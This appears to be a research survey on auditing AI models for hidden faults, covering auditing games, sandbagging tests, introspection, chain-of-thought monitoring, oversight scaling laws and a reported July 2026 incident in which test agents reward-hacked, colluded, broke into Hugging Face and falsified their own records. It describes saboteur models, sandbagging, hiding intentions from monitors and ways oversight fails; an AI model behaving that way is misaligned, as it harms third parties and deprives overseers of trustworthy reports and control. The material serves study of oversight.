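The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. An auditor who can only chat with the model has to get it to reveal its objective, which this model's training discouraged. The training data gives auditors separate evidence that the model cannot withhold. Auditors can also use activations to decide what to ask about. In one audit, an agent guessed from them that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

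A different agent looked for bad behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of the ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model is too few to show which auditing methods work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours and has been trained not to confess to it. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

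An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The table shows its success rates with some of the tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
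| A second AI makes the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the opening words of many of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, a program that tests models in long conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They work by taking the model out of its usual role, in which it has learned to hide its planted behaviour. One such behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had the model write users' messages, many of the imagined users claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism, which it had rarely found by only chatting with the model.

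White-box tools were less useful than in the earlier game, although AuditBench did not test searching the training data. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models trained more effectively not to confess. No tool, white-box or black-box, improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group of models.

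Agents also missed faults when they had evidence of them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. An interpretability tool showed activity related to the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have.

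The success rates overstate how well the agent would serve an overseer, who would still have to work out which of ten guesses is right. Every model in the collection also had a planted behaviour, so the test could not penalise the agent for reporting one in a sound model.

### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran between two of its own teams, with a penalty for false alarms. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The team could restore those two models' full performance at will, which proved that they had the ability.

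The blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbagging models among the five, and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. It classified only one of the five correctly, when tossing a coin for each would get 2.5 right on average. The team caught one sandbagger but suspected all three harmless models. It mistook the other sandbagger, Cedar, for a harmless model and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

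The red team had made one of the harmless models, a small one, look larger. Its low scores reflected its real ability, but the blue team thought there was a 95% chance that it was sandbagging. From the outside, a model that cannot do a task may look the same as one that is deliberately underperforming.

In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It then got two of the five right. The table shows how the main methods performed, including in tests after the game.

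| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed sandbagging and cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Prompting the models to do better | Unreliable |
| Looking for signs of deception in activations | Gave the right signal on one sandbagger, but harmless quirks such as double negatives also set it off |
| Training on one correct example of the task | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but also improved some harmless models |

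The last method raised the team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try it on the task where the other sandbagging model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they have detected it. They warn that it may work less well on models that underperform because of their own goals. It also requires a correct example, which nobody could supply for a task that only a superintelligent system can do. In this game, the examples came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than the ones under test.

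Auditors did much better against models that were not trying to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model deleted the lists of warning signs the monitor looked for, then reported that the service was fixed.

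In its report, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage when summarizing individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations hid this evidence because the harmless models also misbehaved in scattered ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

### Asking the model

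It would be much easier to audit a model that could describe its own faults. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) showed that models trained into a behaviour can sometimes describe it, but according to *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they do not do so reliably. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data did, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

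A model's account of itself could also be made up. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by changing a model's activations and checking whether the model noticed:

1. Ask the model about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations.
2. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents bread.
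3. Add this pattern to the activations while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought.
4. Count a success only if the model says that it does before mentioning bread, and then names the concept correctly.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect one. In one of the odd failures, a model answered after an injection of "ocean", "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

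The success rate also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. Overseers looking for an unknown fault would have to ask vague questions like this.

A model may detect more than it reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model denied in its answers that researchers had inserted a concept, while its activations showed clear signs that it had detected one. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms. But these experiments all test a single inserted concept, and a model may find it much harder to notice a wrong goal or a contradiction between two beliefs.

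### Training models to confess

Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in several hundred copies of one model, then trained a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. Researchers can attach the same adapter to a new version of the model and ask what that version has learned.

With the adapter, the AuditBench agent found the planted behaviour 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report nearly the same rate, 58.0%, for continuing raw text.

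They also tried the adapter on the public copy of the model from the original auditing game. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without the adapter. It never reported that it was trying to score well with reward models. An overseer would still have had to work out that aim from a list of strange habits.

The adapter also often produces false confessions from models that have none of the behaviours used in training. In a test on the two sandbagging models from the UK game, 33.0% of answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for comparable models that did not sandbag. The difference is useful evidence, but auditors cannot rely on any single confession.

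### Faults that nobody planted

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the fault. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that can arise as side effects of training. For example, a company might train a model on ordinary customer-service conversations and unintentionally make it more willing to help with fraud.

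Researchers downloaded 213 modified versions of two open models and used 1,523 test prompts to measure whether each version had become safer or riskier than the original on 13 topics. They then asked the versions whether they had become "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier", so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table shows how often the answers were right for versions that were not used to train the adapters.

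| Model and topics | Unaided | Always the most common answer | Standard adapter | New adapter | Classifier reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, topics used in training | 12.9% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, topics used in training | 29.4% | 53.7% | 52.7% | 60.6% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, new topics | 22.3% | 48.4% | 47.0% | 56.3% | 45.0% |
| Gemma3-12B, new topics | 31.8% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 51.9% | 47.1% |

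Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing. The new adapter, which processes the original model's activations separately from the changes made by later training, did better. But on new topics it beat always giving the most common answer by only eight percentage points for one model and one for the other.

This experiment comes closest of these to studying faults that neither the system nor its designers have noticed. The results suggest that such a fault can leave traces in a model's activations even when the model cannot describe it. But Yoshida and colleagues needed measurements of the faults to train the adapters, so they could only study faults that existing tests detect. Some of the 213 versions may also have had deliberate safety changes, since they didn't limit the collection to accidental ones.

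### What a better audit score means

Once an audit can measure a fault, AI agents can try to remove it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an Anthropic study of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train it out of a small open model.

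The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five public tests of the fault. The researchers measured the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect one that a method closed, which is similar to the PGR. They combined the results using the geometric mean, which penalises neglecting any of the tests. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives a combined figure of 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%.

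The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen, in nearly all the audits with Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced the models' performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

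These checks are good evidence that the agents reduced the ten faults and not only taught the models to pass particular tests. They provide little evidence about other faults. Suppose a model has 100 faults and an audit can detect 60 of them. If training removes 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40, the audit will find 90% fewer faults, but 46 will remain. Auditors of a real model don't know how many faults their audit cannot detect.

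The AuditBench results show that Petri can miss a lot. When the agent used ordinary chat, it found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. When it used Petri's results, it found the concern in only 37, partly because it relied on them too much. Those tests used Petri's standard scenarios, which mostly involve serious sabotage. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot work on a fault that is too new or too rare to have a test.

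In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best set had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri provided both the score that Sonnet 5 was optimising and the final result, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the results on the small models, although the researchers rejected methods that made the model more likely to recognise a test. Anthropic says that such evaluations "are only proxies for real-world misalignment", and that it has not checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

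### Whether planted faults are a fair test

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, whereas a fault that develops gradually may be spread more widely. Shenoy and colleagues found some support for this. With their adapter, models reported two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added the behaviours after training the adapter, but only 8% and 10% of the time when the model on which the adapter was trained already had them. The probing method that Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested likewise detected planted sabotage but not misleading habits from ordinary training.

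Planted faults can also be harder to find than faults that arise by accident in training, because the people who plant them may be trying to defeat the auditors, as the red team in the UK game was. Taylor and colleagues add that a model that has to reason about how to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to whatever the auditors try.

The main argument for planting faults is that the researchers know what the faults are and can count how many the auditors miss. Audits of real models also find unexpected behavior. For example, Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude 4 models had an unplanned tendency towards what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But a list of discoveries doesn't show how many faults were missed, so researchers can calculate a detection rate only for faults that were planted or measured separately.

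That rate applies to auditors and models like the ones in the experiment. AuditBench's models are based on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, and a newer model did the auditing. Even in the experiment where Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, the two had close scores on an index of general ability, at 156 and 158.

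## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents and the reading of AI reasoning

Auditors of a model with a planted objective know there may be something to find. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. The agents had written down what they were doing and why, but nobody was reading it.

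Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular security flaw in a program. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag, and only exploiting the specified flaw counts. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The company intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

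Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

On July 8, agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave notes for each other on a shared service that supplied them with software. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files by July 13. The summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that within four hours the agents could cheat on any task, because they had worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the right one.

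The agents thought this was not enough. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected.

About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this effort. They used login credentials that people had accidentally left exposed online and reached private data and internal systems. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

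### Who noticed, and when

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks before the attack.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
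| July 5 | The shared service had crashed under heavy traffic from agents | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity in OpenAI's research systems | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
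| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Hugging Face recognised some of them from its own investigation |

Agents had gone on to break into OpenAI's own research systems, and that intrusion, not the attack on Hugging Face, set off the alert on July 19. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up an OpenAI address, so the two companies might have made the connection anyway, but OpenAI never detected the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

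The June 27 alert is the most troubling entry. The tool worked, and the responders correctly identified both the test and the message board. But they misjudged how serious the situation was, and a better detector would not have corrected that mistake.

After the attack, OpenAI found more evidence in the records of the research model's training. Cheating and probing the computer systems for weaknesses had both become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI used AI models to search millions of records for such cases, but only once it knew what to look for.

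OpenAI was probably not the only company that failed to notice its models misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate with hindsight, and staff who had let the test continue in June might have done so again despite an alert.

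### How investigators inferred the motive

To explain the attack afterwards, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Most of the transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

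To study motives, they took the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had the model label the reasons each one gave. These were the main results:

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
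| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

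The agents' behaviour is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on believing what an agent wrote about its own motives. They could already generate the flags, so a stolen answer key would have been of little use to many of them. Before the attack, most of the activity on the message board was aimed at making a cheat look legitimate. Both facts fit METR's conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

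OpenAI instead says the agents wanted to cheat by finding solutions online. The behavior was reward hacking on either account, and neither suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

It is less clear why the agents cared so much about one another's success. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group, although several of these believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and it suspects this habit spread to situations where nobody had asked for teamwork. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Its evidence supports a conclusion about what the agents were trying to achieve that week, but not about what they would do in other circumstances.

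### How far to trust the records

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of investigator because copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators never caught the model lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

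The investigators also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI set the dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that in some judgement calls it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity. They learned that agents had falsified parts of their own records only after receiving a nearly complete set on their third visit. In at least 96 transcripts, the recorded result of a command was fake. An earlier search for deception had missed this. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests of the technique.

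The agents tampered with the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, even though a scorer that read the whole transcript would have seen it. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so the agents had never learned to take into account who might read it. The reasoning was often very frank. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

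The records also showed a contradiction like the one in Sparrow, the DeepMind model that avoided racist statements except in poems. An agent asked the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another agent refused, saying this would manipulate a real person, and the first obeyed. Yet both were working with a computer that agents had hacked, and METR thinks the agent that refused had probably joined the attack too.

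A search of all the transcripts found that only three to six agents considered telling a person what was going on, and none did.

The investigators also identified the agents' false belief about how the test was scored, which neither the agents nor OpenAI had recognized as false at the time. The agents had stated this belief many times in their reasoning. Anyone who could read that reasoning and knew how OpenAI had set up the scoring, which the agents did not know, could see the error without special intelligence.

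### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20 and had shut down the research model by July 25. Axios reported that OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI had mainly monitored the written reasoning of coding agents that staff used inside the company. It extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This rule directly addresses the mistake of June 27 by making a pause the default when a test looks suspicious.

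Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* also reports that the new monitors inspect a model's activations as it produces each piece of text, so OpenAI no longer relies only on what its models write. But the probing tests by Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that activations are not fully reliable either.

These measures did not prevent another containment failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In October, OpenAI announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026). OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. They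 found new routes to the internet and communication between supposedly isolated tasks, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

By November, a central system could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a job would stop automatically if a monitor detected that a model had reached the internet. In July, the agents took about eleven and a half hours to get from reading their first internal files at Hugging Face to running their own commands there. An alert, a decision and a halt would now take roughly an hour if everything went to plan, which would have been soon enough. But the 35 seconds start only once a person or a monitor has recognised the problem, and in July that step took the longest.

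### Penalising what a model writes

OpenAI's new monitoring and METR's explanation of the attack both depend heavily on models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

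An experiment at OpenAI illustrates why the design of training matters. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They penalised the model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and often went on cheating.

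Suppose a coding model writes "I'll copy the answer from the old files" and then copies it. The model can avoid a penalty for copying only by not copying, but it can avoid a penalty for writing the sentence by leaving the sentence out and copying anyway. An overseer who read only the reasoning could then think that training had removed the problem, when it had only made the copying harder to detect.

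For this reason, Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. The drawback is that overseers who see a bad intention in the text are not allowed to train directly against it. They can still investigate, stop the model or correct the conditions that led to the intention. But if they reward the model for cleaner-looking text, they may lose their best source of evidence.

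The researchers could detect the continued cheating only because they could recognise it when the model did not mention it. That is feasible when a program plainly skips its tests, but it would be much harder if people did not understand the work well enough to know what cheating looked like.

### Reasoning that never reaches the page

Even if no developer penalises written reasoning, models may come to need it less. Most people can work out 6 × 7 in their heads but have to write down the steps for 647 × 382. Language models can likewise do some of the work in their activations and use text for the rest. As they improve, they may be able to solve harder problems without writing anything down, and a monitor that reads only text would see less of their reasoning. If this ability grows with models' general capability, developers could weaken this kind of oversight without intending to.

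A model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. The agents in July had a strong reason to conceal how they had obtained the flags, but they still discussed it openly in their reasoning. Written reasoning therefore remains useful for overseeing current models, particularly on long tasks that they cannot do entirely in their activations. But this evidence gives little reason to expect that to last, since the agents' openness may have depended on how OpenAI trained them, and more capable models may need to write less.

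### Misconduct that leaves records

Much of the evidence against the agents came from their own carelessness. They crashed a shared service, left tens of thousands of messages where responders could copy them, and stored stolen credentials in an account that led investigators back to them. METR found that they often thought about getting past automatic security checks but only rarely about hiding from people. They put most of their effort into deceiving a scorer because it was their main target.

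On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, and the second escape in September suggests that more warnings may come. But such a warning requires a system capable enough to do serious damage and clumsy enough for people to find out, and nobody knows how long models will remain in that range.

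METR acknowledges that a complete falsification might leave no trace in the transcripts. It thinks this is unlikely to have happened in July, because it would expect to have seen some attempts between the crude tests it found and a perfect deception. This argument is reasonable for agents that were learning by trial and error while being recorded, but it would not apply to a system that could get the falsification right the first time.

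## Whether the evidence extends to superintelligence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote their plans in English, and investigators could follow those plans. A superintelligent system might do work that no person can follow, and nobody can experiment on one yet. But researchers can measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between overseer and system grows, then project the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

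### Ratings for overseers

In each of their four games, one side (the evader) tries to get away with something and the other (the overseer) tries to stop it. Models played both roles against one another, and each received two ratings per game, one for each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which converts a difference in points into a chance of winning. If E is the evader's rating and O is the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

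p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − O) / 400))

If the evader is 400 points ahead, p is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. If the evader is 800 points ahead, p is 1 / (1 + 100), or about 1%.

These are ratings for one particular game, but Engels and colleagues measured the capability gap with general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 400-point lead in general rating may be worth more or less than 400 points in a given game. Suppose an evader and an overseer of equal general ability are evenly matched, but each extra general point adds only half a point to the evader's rating in the game. An evader with a 400-point general lead then has a 200-point lead in the game, and the overseer wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

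Extra ability can also stop mattering. The researchers illustrated this with a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so a model that has found this strategy gains nothing from being cleverer. A model too weak to play properly gains nothing from a small improvement either. The researchers assume that between those two levels, skill at a game rises linearly with general ability.

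The table shows what happened in the four oversight games as models became more capable. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the evader starts 400 general points ahead.

| Game | The evader's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers who vote on whom to eliminate | Both sides improved, overseers faster | 13.5% |
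| Debate | Persuade a judge, against an opponent arguing the other side | Judges improved, debaters did not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | Both sides improved, evaders faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Play an AI trying to escape from a fictional company | Overseers improved, evaders barely did | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, at 51.7%, but this isn't evidence that debate works across a gap of this size, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a player who acted at random would almost never win.

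All four percentages are projections from the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code games actually played, even the strongest evaders did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. That is hard to reconcile with a 10% success rate for overseers unless the lines keep diverging beyond the models tested. The projections assume they do, with no levelling off. Stronger evaders won more often only because more of their altered programs worked as planned. Their working programs were no better at fooling the overseer than those from weaker models.

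The Wargames figure is even weaker evidence. A third model narrated each game and decided after five simulated months whether the AI had escaped. This narrator reused story elements, such as a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, whom the AI tried to manipulate in 12% of the stories. The evaders were also instructed to deceive in every game, and a model that had developed its own reasons to deceive might behave differently.

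These results are a poor basis for predicting how often people would catch a superintelligent system. They are more useful for showing that researchers should measure how much each side gains from extra ability and which side has the advantage when the two are equally capable.

### Chains of overseers

One response to a large capability gap is to divide it into small ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger model. If that goes well, people trust the stronger model to oversee a still stronger one, and so on up to the system they are worried about. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table above already assume the best possible number of steps.

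The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The next table applies the Elo formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming one general point is worth one point in the game for both sides.

| Number of steps | Evenly matched at equal ability | Overseer 400 points ahead at equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% × 24% = 5.8% | 76% × 76% = 58% |
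| 4 | 36% at each step, 1.7% overall | 85% at each step, 52% overall |

In the middle column, smaller steps are easier, but not by enough to make up for needing more of them. In the last column, the task favours overseers, and two steps work better than one or four. Engels and colleagues prove that when overseers have a very large advantage, the best number of steps approaches the gap multiplied by ln 10 / 400, or about 2.3 steps for every 400 points. When the task favours the evader, their calculations suggest that a single step is best.

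They also consider what happens if the whole procedure has to work for each new generation of AI systems and one failure means losing control for good. If the chance of failure is 10% per generation, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven generations. If the chance of failure is 1%, this takes 69 generations. For comparison, they cite a US safety standard for nuclear reactors that limits the chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per year.

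Multiplying the chances assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and they warn that dependence between steps could make the errors in a real chain worse or milder. If the four steps in the last column always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 85% of the time instead of 52%. A weakness shared across steps can therefore improve a chain's odds, because the failures happen together. But when several overseers check the same piece of work, a shared weakness makes them more likely to miss a problem, because they tend to miss the same ones.

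### Overseers with the same blind spots

Suppose two overseers check the same 1,000 faults and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second overseer catches 90 of the 100 faults that the first one missed, and 10 get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, all 100 get past both.

In an intermediate case, neither overseer can recognise 50 of the faults, and each independently misses 50 of the other 950. Both would miss only two or three of those 950, so about 53 faults would get through, five times as many as if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more overseers with the same blind spot could not bring the total below 50.

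Each overseer misses 100 faults in all three cases, so testing them separately would give a detection rate of 90% every time and would not reveal how well they work as a pair.

The same arithmetic applies to combining different safety methods, which is the approach the leading labs hope to rely on. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one. The SLMJury study of AI judges found that overlap is a particular concern for AI overseers.

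### When AI does the safety research

Developers increasingly expect AI systems to do the research that makes the next generation safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe this plan as a chain in which Agent 0 helps produce the evidence that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on to superintelligence. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

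They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. For example, researchers often study a small model that they have deliberately made deceptive. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to a much larger model that nobody made deceptive on purpose. If people tend to get this wrong, agents that learn from their feedback will get it wrong too, in ways that reviewers are unlikely to notice.

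Errors can also arise when every result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one AI agent, each providing evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI agents behave, together they are much weaker evidence than they appear.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose half of all possible successors are schemers, and each paper always clears a safe successor but has a 50% chance of clearing a schemer. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten clear a given schemer is one in 1,024, so about 0.1% of the successors that all ten clear are schemers.

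Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is, all ten papers will clear any successor. Out of 1,000 successors, 500 are safe and pass. Of the 500 schemers, 100 pass because the theory is wrong, and fewer than one of the others passes by luck. About 100 of the 600 that pass are therefore schemers, or 17%. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change that figure.

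Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a worse problem among AI researchers than among human researchers, because copies of one model have the same weights and training and can produce far more papers than people can compare. Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested.

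Many of the agents' errors are currently easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People also spotted the cheating in Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study by reading how the agents' methods worked.

Science usually corrects its mistakes through further experiments. Physicists long believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a better theory. But if people mistakenly believe that a superintelligent system is safe, they could release it before anyone can correct the mistake.

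Bowkis and colleagues do not think current forms of debate solve this, because debate usually treats a claim as a deductive argument in which the judge can settle one step. A safety assessment combines many uncertain findings that depend on one another. The prover-estimator protocol allows for this dependence, but only in stable arguments, and an argument from ten papers that rely on one doubtful theory would not be stable.

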